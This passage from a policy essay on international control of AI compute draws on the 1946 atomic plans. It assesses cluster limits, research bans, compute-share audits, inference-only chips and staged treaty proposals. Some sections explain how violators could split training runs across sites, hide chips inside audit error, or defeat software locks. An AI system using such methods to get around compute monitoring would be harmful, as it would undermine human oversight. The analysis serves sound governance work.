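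Checking inference is also harder than checking training. The authority would have to distinguish a model that is improving an AI algorithm from one that is helping a customer with similar code, which means looking at what people ask it. The authority would also have to know about every copy of the model. Scher and Thiergart suggest strong security to keep a model's parameters inside one data centre, and close supervision of that site. This can't be done for models whose parameters are already public.

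A violator could try to evade the cluster limit by splitting a run among many sites. Performing 10^24 FLOP in 90 days would take about 320 H100s, or 20 clusters of 16. At the 2025 price of roughly $500,000 per cluster, these would cost $10 million, which is little for a state or a large company. Slow connections would waste some of the computing, but even if this added 30 percent to the cost, as Scher and Thiergart allowed for much larger groups, the total would be $13 million.

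The draft by Scher and colleagues addresses this by counting separate groups as a single cluster if they work together on a job or are connected at more than 25 gigabits per second, a speed that ordinary internet connections outside data centres do not reach. It also limits the total memory of an unmonitored cluster, since memory determines how large a model each site can hold. These rules make the 20 linked clusters illegal, but they are still hard to find because each one looks lawful until an investigator discovers the connection.

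Better methods of splitting a run would make the problem worse. Some methods already let each group work separately for long periods before combining results, which would also weaken link limits. In the example of the 128 chips, one exchange of gradients took 14 hours, which is impractical if it has to happen at every step but manageable if once every few days is enough.

### How better algorithms loosen a fixed limit

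Even if nobody cheated, a fixed limit would allow more capable models every year. Scher and colleagues assume, based on a 2024 estimate, that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls threefold a year. The table shows how their limits would have to fall to keep the largest permitted model equally capable.

| Years after the start | Ban on runs above (FLOP) | Largest unmonitored cluster (H100-equivalents) |
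|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 0.2 |

Soon after the fourth year, a run of 10^22 FLOP, which needs no approval, could produce a model that would have taken 10^24 FLOP at the start. The draft's own example, DeepSeek-V3, was released at the end of 2024 and took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the proposed limit. After two years of threefold annual progress, matching it would take about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so a developer might now do so with a run that inspectors could lawfully approve.

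The threefold figure is an average of uneven progress. In the same estimate, a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, accounts for a 7.2-fold saving, or about two years' progress at once. A similar invention during the agreement could make a limit that had been safe dangerous with very little warning. The average may also be too low for the coming years, because it comes from a period when people did nearly all the research. Fist and colleagues think it is unclear how much automated research will speed up progress.

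An authority that lowered its limits on training compute in line with the price of AI services would probably tighten them at the wrong rate. Prices fall partly because of cheaper chips, better software for serving customers, and competition between providers, none of which reduces the FLOP needed to train a model of a given ability. Developers sometimes make a model cheaper to use by training a smaller one for longer, which can increase the training compute.

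### Falling limits, research bans and rules on shares of compute

As algorithms improve, the obvious response is to lower the limits. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body tests models from approved runs to see how capable a model a given amount of training now produces. If it finds a danger, its director can lower a threshold immediately. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either the United States or China can block approval. Each reduction would make some previously lawful work illegal, so both countries would face considerable pressure to block it.

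Lower limits also affect more people. In the table, the permitted cluster shrinks to less than one H100 by the third year. If it kept shrinking at that rate, the authority would eventually need to supervise home computers. Scher and colleagues think such monitoring would be wrong even if it were possible.

They would therefore restrict research so that the limits would not have to fall so fast. The restrictions would cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, techniques for training across scattered sites, and the design and manufacture of more efficient AI chips. The technical body would ban some of this work and allow the rest under supervision. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

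Finding violators would partly require keeping track of people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, while some 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. The United States and China would interview researchers, follow their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Large secret projects would probably attract attention, but a few people with ordinary computers could work undetected on an entirely new approach to AI. If AI systems can do the research, there may be even fewer people to interview.

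A research ban would have serious drawbacks. Scientists would lose the freedom to study and publish in parts of their field, and the public would lose some useful inventions, including chips that need less electricity. In the United States, it could also conflict with the constitutional protection of speech. The government once tried to stop a magazine from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case in 1979 before the Supreme Court could rule on the principle. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they defend it here because they want a halt that could last for decades and don't believe limits on hardware alone could hold for that long.

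Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone can keep a particular capability out of reach indefinitely. They would use verification to monitor the most advanced systems, so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. If governments needed more time, they could restrict chip production to slow the growth of compute, at considerable cost. How strict the research limits must be therefore depends on whether the agreement has to stop progress for decades or only delay it until defences are ready.

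Several proposals from 2026 use a measure other than the size of a training run. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter that summer asking the American government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Fist and colleagues are less sure that a slowdown would be worth its risks. If one became necessary, they would set thresholds for dangerous levels of automated research and encourage any company that passed one to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to wider use of existing AI.

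Such rules would depend on knowing what companies do with all their chips. Lifland argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) that the same is true of almost any restriction on AI research, including one that never mentions compute, because a company could do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. He proposes that companies regularly report how much compute goes to AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the figures. In an example by Dean and Larsen, a company would cut research on new capabilities from 66 percent of its compute to 20 percent and use 51 percent to serve customers.

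Unlike a limit on training runs, rules on shares of compute also cover the small experiments and internal inference that now make up much of AI research. They can also tolerate larger errors. Dean and Larsen think that simple logs would not withstand determined cheating, but that extra auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of a company's compute, a firm with a million H100-equivalents could hide the work of 60,000. Those chips could perform a banned run of 10^24 FLOP in about 12 hours, so an error of that size would make the limit proposed by Scher and colleagues ineffective. It would matter much less to a rule that cuts a category from 66 percent of compute to 20 percent.

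Deciding what belongs in each category is difficult. A method that makes training cheaper might come from safety research or from product development, and a company under pressure would have a strong incentive to call it safety research. Auditors can measure chip-hours with instruments, but to judge a job's purpose they would have to read the code and understand the research, and the two governments would have to accept their judgment.

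## What changes when the input is a commercial product

Auditors who check how a company divides its computing between research and customers would be examining the private records of some of the world's richest firms. The planners of 1946 hardly faced this problem, because the American government owned Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* refers only to the "present limited commercial uses" of uranium. Zaidi and Dafoe note that states funded and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, when it was used in only a few places and its economic value was unclear. By contrast, private companies in many countries buy AI chips, and more than a billion people use the services that run on them.

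### Compensating the owners

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have spent $1.1 trillion since 2023 on data centres, chips and power, with another $745 billion expected in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (2026). Bloomberg counts more than $3 trillion in future spending commitments by these four companies and Oracle, as reported in IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026). About $1.3 trillion of this is rent under future leases, and $1.9 trillion is for other purchases, such as equipment and energy. The total includes some spending unrelated to AI, such as content licences and Meta's consumer devices, but excludes existing leases and debts. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) gives a similar figure from Morgan Stanley for a different group of seven companies, including Nvidia.

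These commitments are about five times the $625 billion it would cost, at 2025 prices, to buy every AI chip sold by the end of that year. An authority that bought every chip would therefore settle only part of the owners' claims. *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (Murugaboopathy) reports the clearest example, Oracle, which has promised $260 billion under leases that have not yet begun. Most of this is for data centres that should open between Oracle's 2027 and 2029 financial years, on leases that generally run for 15 to 19 years. If an agreement limited the number of chips in 2029, Oracle would still owe rent on halls it could not fill.

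Who bears such losses depends on the kind of control. Under American law, the government must pay for property it takes but usually owes nothing for restricting how owners use their property. Licensing would therefore cost governments less than taking ownership, but it would leave more of the loss with companies and give them more reason to fight it.

An international authority would also need its own money to buy anything. The European Coal and Steel Community could tax production at up to 1 percent. A 1 percent tax on $745 billion of yearly spending would raise about $7.5 billion a year, and the authority would need more than 80 years of that revenue to pay for the chips sold by the end of 2025.

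### The cost of delay

A slow licence is expensive even if the authority grants it in the end. Suppose that 100,000 H100s cost $30,000 each, or $3 billion in total, and lose their value evenly over five years. A three-month wait for permission to switch them on would cost the owner

$3 billion × 3 ÷ 60 = $150 million

before rent, interest or lost customers. A uranium mine that waits three months still has all its ore.

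Delay is also a problem because the sums at stake grow while governments negotiate. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports commitments of more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. Each new lease adds a landlord, a lender and a power company whose income depends on the chips running. Some borrowers have little room for losses. Murugaboopathy reports that Oracle's debts at the end of May were about 4.4 times its annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. A sudden limit could therefore hurt its lenders too. This is a good reason to announce limits years ahead, even though a slow transition leaves more hardware to supervise.

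### Why Baruch left the mines in private hands

The 1946 plan lost part of its ownership principle to business objections before Baruch presented it at the United Nations. Baruch, a financier, chose most of his team from business. One of them, the mining engineer Fred Searls, doubted that an authority could manage every source of uranium. Another, the banker John Hancock, argued that international ownership violated the rights of private enterprise. He also thought that a country would refuse to hand over mines that were important to its economy and produced uranium only as a by-product. Hancock preferred more inspection. Acheson answered that the Russians would not accept inspection as the main safeguard, and the two men never settled the question.

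Baruch sided with his own team, so private companies would go on mining and refining under the Authority's supervision, although a later American memorandum still gave the Authority ownership of all the uranium and thorium they produced. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that Baruch may have changed the plan to protect the independence of private industry, to reduce the risk to the United States if the Soviet Union broke its word, or to look like the plan's author instead of a "messenger boy" for the consultants.

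The change weakened the plan's simplest safeguard. Any mine that the Authority did not run was illegal under the consultants' version, but a private mine could be lawful under Baruch's, so inspectors had to establish whether all of its ore had reached the Authority.

However, the objections should not be dismissed as lobbying, since later discoveries of uranium proved Searls right. The people who know an industry best often have an interest in how governments regulate it, as the chip industry's conflicting statements about tracking suggest. An authority therefore needs enough engineers of its own to judge their claims.

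The owners of AI chips would also exert far more pressure than the mining companies did. Uranium was a minor product in 1946, yet its producers won a major concession within three months of Baruch's appointment.

### Secrets and rival inspectors

An inspector inside a data centre could learn how its operator connects and cools the chips. One who checks training records could see methods that took a developer years to find. The data centre may also hold the files of banks, hospitals and foreign governments that never agreed to an inspection.

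West German officials had a similar fear in 1967, that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to spy on Western nuclear companies. They accepted inspection anyway, partly because it could convince Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of 1946 has the Authority's staff visit private laboratories "in the dual role of research workers and inspectors", in the hope that offering help would make inspection more welcome. That might have suited the atomic industry of the time, which barely existed. In today's AI industry, an inspector who also did research would be a competitor with the right to enter a company's sites, and their advice to one company could easily reveal what they had learned at another. A compute authority would probably have to keep its researchers away from commercial sites, so its inspectors would know less about the newest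 methods.

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe proposed a theory in 2023 to explain why secrets wreck some arms control talks and not others. Nearly all military technology has some civilian use, so they ask two questions about each technology. The first is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use, which depends on what the equipment looks like, how states develop it, where they deploy it and how quickly they can convert it. The second is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which they call its integration.

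If military and civilian uses look alike, states need closer inspection to catch cheating. If the technology is widely used, closer inspection reveals more information unrelated to the agreement. Talks are most likely to fail when both are true, because states then need close inspection but have the most to lose by allowing it. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the dead zone. They tested the idea on 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time, making 29 cases.

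| Military use easy to recognise? | Widely used? | Cases | Examples | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 2 | Long-range rockets after 1970, early satellites | Agreements with few problems over inspection |
| Yes | Yes | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Agreements with little or no inspection |
| No | No | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology | Some agreements, with close inspection or narrow limits |
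| No | Yes | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones, later satellites | Almost no agreements |

Rockets and satellites are the most useful cases because they moved between categories. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. The same rockets carried warheads and spacecraft, so the United States wanted inspectors at both kinds of launch site, but the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known launch centres. Once American intelligence could tell them apart from a distance, the United States dropped its demand for inspectors and the two countries agreed on limits for missiles.

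In 1967 states agreed to ban nuclear weapons in orbit without inspections, since there were few satellites and their purposes were fairly clear. A decade later, both armies and businesses relied on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle, which Washington insisted was civilian. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

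Nuclear plants are as hard to classify as those spacecraft, but they are separate from the rest of the economy. An inspector at a reactor learns very little about a country's tanks or car industry, which helps explain why so many states allow inspections.

The theory holds everything else equal, but it allows for the influence of the balance of power and domestic politics. The scores are judgments, and some of the groups are small. The one agreement in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, still supports the argument because it has serious verification problems.

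### Where AI chips belong

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone because only access to a system's inner workings would reveal a military purpose, and that access could expose secrets from many other fields. They suggest that states limit what they do with AI instead of what they possess, though other states could then respond only after the damage was done. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), the Russian political scientist Vadim Kozyulin says an IAEA for AI is unlikely because the technology has so many users, spreads quickly and fits into so many other systems. He calls verification of a complete ban practically impossible.

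Both arguments are about AI in general. The 24 technologies do not include AI chips, because Vaynman and Volpe left out components that cannot be weapons by themselves, such as microprocessors. AI chips would score badly on both of their scales. An army and a bank can use the same chip in the same kind of building, and an operator can switch it between them by loading different software. Most of the economy also uses these chips.

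But an agreement on compute does not have to separate military from civilian work. Inspectors counting chips only need to recognise the hardware, and large AI data centres contain little else. A limit on training-run size applies to armies and companies alike. Counting chips is therefore more like the naval treaties of the 1920s, which relied on the visible guns and armour of warships, than the failed talks on satellites. Checking what the chips compute is much closer to the dead zone, especially if the agreement covers inference, because inspectors would then have to examine customers' work.

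### Denatured uranium and restricted chips

Controls would burden commercial users much less if an authority could sell them a version of the input that was useless for forbidden work. The planners of 1946 believed they had found one in "denatured" nuclear fuel, named after the industrial alcohol that manufacturers make undrinkable.

To denature plutonium or uranium, a producer mixes in another isotope, a form of the same element with a different atomic weight. The two behave alike chemically, so ordinary chemical processes can't separate them. In plutonium, the added isotope was plutonium-240, which constantly gives off neutrons. These can start the chain reaction too early and make a bomb explode with less force than intended. Because of this problem, American scientists abandoned their simplest design for a plutonium bomb in July 1944.

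*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* describes denatured material as unusable in effective bombs "by any methods we now know" unless someone removes the added isotope. It estimates that a state seizing a power reactor's fuel might need two or three years to make a few weapons. The consultants warned that new discoveries could change this. But the details were secret, and the public heard a simpler account. Time magazine called denaturing the "heart & soul" of the plan.

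Twelve scientists from the bomb programme, including Oppenheimer, tried to correct this impression on 9 April 1946. They explained that denaturing would in some cases only weaken a bomb, and could not by itself remove the danger of atomic war. They also thought it unwise to count on even a year's warning without reasonable assurance that nobody had a plant for separating the isotopes.

The belief lasted for another thirty years, as Jones (2018) recounts in *Reactor-Grade Plutonium and Nuclear Weapons*. In 1962 the United States successfully tested a bomb made with the kind of plutonium that power reactors produce, but kept the material's origin secret. In the 1970s France and West Germany agreed to sell Pakistan and Brazil plants that extract plutonium from used fuel. The Germans defended their sale by claiming that plutonium for weapons could contain at most 2 percent plutonium-240, although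 the American standard was 6 percent.

In 1976 a research team that included Jones found two declassified memos from 1945. One showed that a bomb of the Nagasaki type would release about one kiloton of energy even if the chain reaction began at the worst possible moment. The explosion would be lethal over an area about 30 percent as large as that of the Hiroshima bomb. The American government then told others that the idea of denatured plutonium was "fallacious", and in 1977 it disclosed the 1962 test. Neither sale went through. Many people in the nuclear industry still rejected the finding, and in 1993 a director of Tokyo Electric Power compared making a bomb from such plutonium to building a plane out of iron.

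Diluting nuclear fuel to make it unusable in bombs worked better for uranium than for plutonium, and it was a mistake to treat the two the same way. Uranium fuel diluted with enough ordinary uranium cannot make a bomb until someone enriches it again, and most power reactors run on this kind of fuel.

A compute agreement might try something similar by restricting some chips to inference. Designers could leave out the fast links that training needs, or add a lock that blocks training jobs. Buyers could then serve customers without a licence for each job, and inspectors could focus on unrestricted chips.

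Given the plutonium story, one of the first questions to ask is how long a determined owner would need to undo the restriction. Separating isotopes takes a large plant, but an owner might defeat a software lock in days and then use the same method on every chip of that model. Missing links between chips are harder to replace, although they would matter less with training methods that exchange data less often.

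A restricted product may also still be dangerous. A weakened bomb could still destroy part of a city, and an owner could still use inference-only chips for automated AI research. Training and inference also overlap, since developers now improve models partly by having them attempt many problems and learn from the successes. Inference-only chips could do much of this work by running the attempts, then pass the results to a smaller number of unrestricted chips.

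The authority would also need a way to take the product back. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* warns that the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed". Its 1946 plan partly addressed this by having the Authority only lease the fuel, which reactors would use up and need to replace. A chip bought outright keeps working for years after an engineer discovers how to train on it. Leases, or licences that expire unless the authority renews them, would keep chip users dependent on the authority in a similar way.

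Claims about restricted chips would be easier to test than the claims about plutonium, which secrecy kept outside scientists from testing. An authority could pay independent teams to try to train models on the chips, then publish the results before it approved any sales.

### Countries with little compute

A cap on chips would also determine how they are divided among countries. The United States and China have more than four fifths of the AI compute sold since 2022, and countries with almost four fifths of the world's people share the rest. If negotiators froze every country's holdings, the other countries would be promising never to catch up with those two.

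The same problem came up in 1946. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposes spreading plants and stockpiles among nations for security. It also asks how to place the plants so that their heat and electricity go where people most need them, and how the Authority should share out the materials left for national and private use, "and at what cost". The consultants expected that practical answers could be found but did not provide a formula.

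Any formula for dividing compute among countries would favour some over others. Quotas based on population would favour India and Nigeria, although it would take them years to build enough data centres and power supply to use their full shares. Quotas based on present use would favour the United States. Negotiators could let countries sell the quota they did not need. This would at least pay poorer countries for accepting the cap, but the richest buyers might again end up with nearly all the chips.

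Access to computing is easier to share than the chips themselves. If the authority reserved 1 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, it would have 200,000 to offer to scientists, hospitals and companies in countries with few of their own. That is about twice the estimated capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger. The machines could stay in supervised buildings, so this would add little to inspectors' work. But a country that only rents computing time can lose it in a political dispute, and some governments would insist on having the hardware on their own soil.

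Their demands would carry weight because the agreement depends on their cooperation. A country outside the agreement could host a hidden cluster or resell chips to a violator, and would have little reason to refuse to do so if it gained nothing from the agreement.

### How commerce can help

Companies already keep many of the records an authority would want, and investors and tax officials check some of them. American firms must disclose large leases in the notes to their accounts before the buildings are ready. Murugaboopathy used these notes to add up $1.09 trillion of future rent at five companies in August 2026. Oracle's notes revealed new data centres up to three years in advance, when no satellite could have seen them.

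Such accounts cannot replace a chip register. Amazon's figure, for example, also covers warehouses and aircraft. Private companies disclose much less, and secret government projects disclose nothing. But a company that reported large data centre leases to investors and few chips to the authority would have to explain the difference, and lying to investors is already a crime in many countries.

Competition may also make some owners more willing to accept limits than their lobbying suggests. Alphabet and Meta, two of the most profitable companies in the world, now spend more cash than they take in, according to IT之家. Each may be spending partly because it fears that its competitors will get ahead. Competition law would normally forbid them to agree on a limit, but a government or an international authority could impose one on them all. Such a limit would appeal most to companies that think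 they have overspent, and least to those that have already signed long leases or expect to win.

Finally, access to chips can be a reward for joining. A few suppliers serve nearly all buyers, so an agreement among their governments could reserve new chips for members, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade in some chemicals with non-members. Because each generation of chips is better than the last, a country that left would fall further behind every year, even if it kept all the chips it had. The offer would be most attractive to countries with no chip industry. It would be less attractive to China, which can make some of its own chips, and would matter little to the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

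## Step-by-step plans for AI compute

Even if access to new chips persuaded countries to join an authority, someone would still have to plan the first month and the first year. Most writers on AI compute describe the finished system and leave the transition to diplomats, as the consultants of 1946 would have preferred to do. Two plans, however, set out steps ending in international limits on training runs. In 2026, governments and scholars also proposed several first steps that could fit into such a plan, though few of these proposals mention chips.

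### Six stages toward a halt

Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want to halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task. An appendix to their draft agreement describes how the United States and China might reach such a halt. They offer it as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

1. The two leaders sign a declaration that rules out certain uses of AI. They promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or election systems. Each country begins to track chips and AI research, declares a limited part of what it finds, and pays for early work on verification.
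2. Senior officials open secure channels to each other. Once a year, each side gives the other a confidential account of its most consequential AI systems, including their purpose, abilities and hardware and the location and capacity of the data centres. Model parameters and algorithms stay secret. Each side also gives notice of training runs above an agreed size, and other countries can join by disclosing their own data centres.
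3. The two governments negotiate the binding rules: the ban on large runs, the gathering of chips into monitored sites, the supervision of chip production and the limits on research. They also test their methods for checking what chips are doing.
4. The agreement takes effect.
5. Governments and scientists use the time to work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous, from the control of the systems themselves to unemployment and the concentration of power.
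6. The world puts the solutions into practice and develops superintelligence under continued coordination.

From Stage Four, the Executive Council led by the United States and China governs the agreement. The technical body can change definitions and methods unless the Council vetoes the change, but amending the agreement itself requires consensus in the Council. Other member states may recommend amendments, which the Council may ignore, and may attend a review conference every three years.

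The plan has six stages but transfers control in only one, Stage Four. Before then, countries share only information. In Stage Four, the ban, the inspections and the monitored sites all begin together, and only the deadlines for registering smaller clusters come later. A government that exchanges lists of data centres with its rival would therefore learn little about whether that rival will accept inspectors.

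The schedule has no dates and no conditions for moving from one stage to the next. Scher and colleagues say only that they expect governments to take more substantial steps as political will grows. The Council and the technical body cannot judge progress in the early stages, because neither body will exist until the agreement creates it. In Stages One to Three, only the US and Chinese governments can decide whether enough has happened to move on, and either can end the process by doing nothing.

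Another problem with the order of the steps is that governments must know where the largest clusters are before the agreement takes effect. The compulsory reports and inspections that could establish this don't begin until Stage Four, and the Stage Two disclosures are unchecked. Scher and colleagues would use national intelligence to locate the clusters.

An unchecked declaration can also do harm later. A government that left 50,000 chips off its list in Stage Two would have to keep hiding them in Stage Four or admit that it had lied. The parties could avoid this by agreeing at the start that either side may correct its early declarations without penalty before the binding rules begin.

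### An American pause before an agreement

Anthony Aguirre would have the United States act before it has a partner. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* give an example in four steps:

1. The American government asks companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The request covers companies based in the United States, companies doing business there, and users of chips manufactured there. Washington urges other countries to take similar steps and warns that it may lift its pause if they refuse.
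2. Within about a year, American rules require developers to register large runs, and chipmakers to build controls into their hardware and software. Fast clusters above a certain size, roughly 500 H100s at top speed, need regular permission from a remote "governor" that receives data on their use. Operators report their total computing to a national agency.
3. The United States, China and any other countries with advanced chip factories negotiate an agreement and create an agency modelled on the IAEA. Members must impose hardware rules at least as strict as the American ones. Operators now report to the international agency as well as to their own governments.
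4. The hardware itself reports to the agency. The agency agrees limits on computing with the member states, which turn them into law, and it can lower or raise the limits later.

Aguirre's sequence gives the agency powers more gradually than the one by Scher and colleagues. The agency first receives operators' figures, then direct readings from the chips, and only then a role in setting limits. Scher and colleagues' draft restricts training but not the use of finished models, whereas Aguirre would also cap the computing speed of a running system. He would add up all the models that contribute to one result, so a team of cooperating AI agents would count as a single system.

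This plan reverses the order of Baruch's. American developers stop first, and China gives up nothing until it has seen them stop, so it could hardly repeat the Soviet complaint about having to go first. But the United States alone would judge whether other countries had done enough, and could restart its training runs if it thought they had not.

American officials would mainly worry about losing their lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* is more optimistic, because Chinese developers keep up partly by copying American models and methods and would have less to copy if American developers slowed down. On this analysis, limiting American developers' compute would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it.

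The two estimates partly concern different policies. ChinaTalk considers a slowdown, in which American developers still move forward, whereas Aguirre's pause fixes a ceiling on the size of training runs. Chinese developers could eventually reach and pass that ceiling. Even if the American lead were slightly more than a year, the time Aguirre allows for the American rules could use up most of it before international talks produced anything. Better algorithms would still let American developers improve their models below the ceiling, so the margin may be wider.

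ChinaTalk also concludes, unlike either plan, that if the United States can slow down safely by itself, it can regulate its own companies without an agreement with China. Such regulation would reduce the most urgent danger if American developers are closest to dangerous systems, but it would not stop a Chinese developer from building the same systems a year or so later.

Hardware is a weak point in Aguirre's plan. The first pause needs no special hardware, because American courts and investigators can deal with a company that breaks the law. Every later step relies on chips that accurately measure and report their own use. Software updates could add some of this to existing chips, but Aguirre accepts that a robust version needs new generations of hardware. As of 2026, engineers had not produced a good enough mechanism. Until they do, the international agency would receive figures written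 by the operators themselves. The plan also does not say who would certify that the hardware is ready for the agency to rely on.

### Opening moves by experts and governments

In September 2026, ahead of a meeting between President Trump and President Xi, the American scholar Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and the Chinese scholar Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published a set of proposals that news reports compared to nuclear safeguards. Their papers are in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both scholars belong to a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

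According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, the papers concern how armed forces use AI, so the comparison with nuclear safeguards is misleading if it suggests inspectors and material accounting. Sisson would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Jiang proposes that AI should never decide by itself to use nuclear weapons, and that the two countries should share a definition of "meaningful human control" so they don't use the same words for different levels of autonomy. He also wants a military hotline for incidents involving AI.

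These ideas resemble Stage One and part of Stage Two of the schedule by Scher and colleagues. Two governments could adopt all of them without counting any chips. The ideas might still help a compute agreement indirectly, because inspectors will sometimes misread what they find, and a working hotline lets the accused government explain quickly.

The Norwegian and Finnish governments launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) at the United Nations on 21 September. It asks companies to accept compulsory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments to develop common standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that can set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

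The call had 22 signatures, on behalf of 20 countries and the European Commission. The Netherlands signed, which matters because ASML is Dutch. The United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan did not, so most of the chip supply chain was missing. The text does not mention chips or set any dates. According to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, the initiative does not ask anyone to slow down research either.

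Its sponsors have also left open what form the institution would take. President Stubb of Finland would prefer something like the IAEA within the United Nations, but does not want governments to reject the idea just because the UN would host it. Prime Minister Støre of Norway looks to the G7 and the G20, which he considers more focused. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Britain, which had not signed, intends to make AI a top priority of its G20 presidency in 2027.

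A third text, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), followed on 9 November. President Macron of France brought together governments and seven companies for it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Developers pledged to disclose known risks and to plan ways to interrupt their models. Libnanews notes that the French communiqué gave no timetable or penalties.

An institution that verifies capability thresholds would need to find out when a model had crossed one. The Norwegian-Finnish call puts company testing and incident reports first, which would give the institution some evidence. But developers will not submit undeclared models for testing. Without records of chips and training runs, the institution could convene states only about models that companies chose to disclose.

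### A standards body without inspectors

In *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December, Trager (2026), who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, made the most developed case for a modest start. He sees little hope at present of a binding US-China treaty on the pace of AI. He proposes a body that governments could set up within months through a summit declaration.

His main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which fights money laundering. It began in 1989 with a short paragraph in a G7 declaration. Its staff assess whether a country's laws and regulators are effective, but do not inspect banks themselves. Countries that fail are put on a grey or black list. Banks then hesitate to do business there, because a mistake could lead to billions in fines and the loss of access to dollar payments. The organisation has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have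 promised to apply its standards.

An AI body would work in a similar way:

1. The members adopt common safety standards. These might forbid the development of models that pose serious biological risks, require outside evaluations, and permit AI to develop its own successors only under strict supervision and with a means of stopping it.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own rules and enforces them.
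3. The body certifies the countries that meet the standards and names those that do not.
4. Members trade AI technology only with certified countries.

The body could track what companies do by obtaining data from the firms that supply computing power and, under separate agreements, information from leading developers. Trager expects China and the United States to join, particularly if their trading partners do.

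The standards cover safety practices, but the penalty is restricted access to compute and the supplies needed to make it. Trager's examples include the Netherlands refusing to ship lithography machines, South Korea refusing to sell memory, and Japan and Taiwan withholding materials for chipmaking. Members could also deny advanced chips and cloud services. The body would therefore use the concentrated supply chain to apply pressure without owning or licensing any of it.

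The United States and China would be much harder to pressure than small countries. A small country that wanted to host data centres for an unregulated developer could lose its supply of chips, which would leave violators fewer places to hide a cluster. But FATF relies on banks' fear of losing access to dollars, and no group of AI importers has comparable leverage over the two leading powers.

Public laws are easy to check, as Trager points out, because people abroad can read California's law to see whether American companies must report incidents. It is harder to establish whether those companies obey. A ban on trade with uncertified countries also requires knowing where chips go after their first sale. For that, the members would need something close to a chip register, which they would have to create themselves if the body had no inspectors to demand it.

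### The plans side by side

The table compares the proposals as sequences. "None" under stage condition means that the proposal gives no test for moving forward.

| Plan | First step | First input | Stage condition | Control at the end | Who decides | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | US-Chinese declaration, early tracking of chips | Chips | None; steps grow with political will | Inspection close to custody; large runs banned | Executive Council, by consensus | The Council lifts the limits; a member can leave after 12 months' notice |
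| Aguirre | American pause on the largest runs | Training runs | About a year for the American rules, none afterwards | Direct reporting by chips; states enforce agreed limits | Washington, later the agency with its members | Washington lifts the pause; later, the agency raises the limit |
| Sisson and Jiang | Red lines for military AI and a hotline | None | None | None over compute | The two governments | Either government stops observing it |
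| Norway and Finland | Testing by companies, shared incident reports | None | None | Possibly verification by a new institution | Undecided | No halt to end |
| Trager | A summit declaration that creates a standards body | Exports of chips and chipmaking tools, as a penalty | One stage, with later measures to build on it | National rules, certification and limits on trade | The body's members | No halt to end; members update the standards |

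No plan in the table would transfer ownership of chips, and only the draft by Scher and colleagues comes close to proposing custody of them. Unlike the 1946 plan, these plans have at least part of a schedule. But they leave more of the final institution undecided than the 1946 plan, which began with a nearly complete list of what the authority should own.

None of these plans pairs specific American and Chinese concessions. Scher and colleagues come closest with their annual exchange of information, although the Chinese answers would reveal more than the American ones. A fairer exchange might match a full list of Chinese chips with unpublished information from the American side, such as how American developers divide their compute between research and serving customers.

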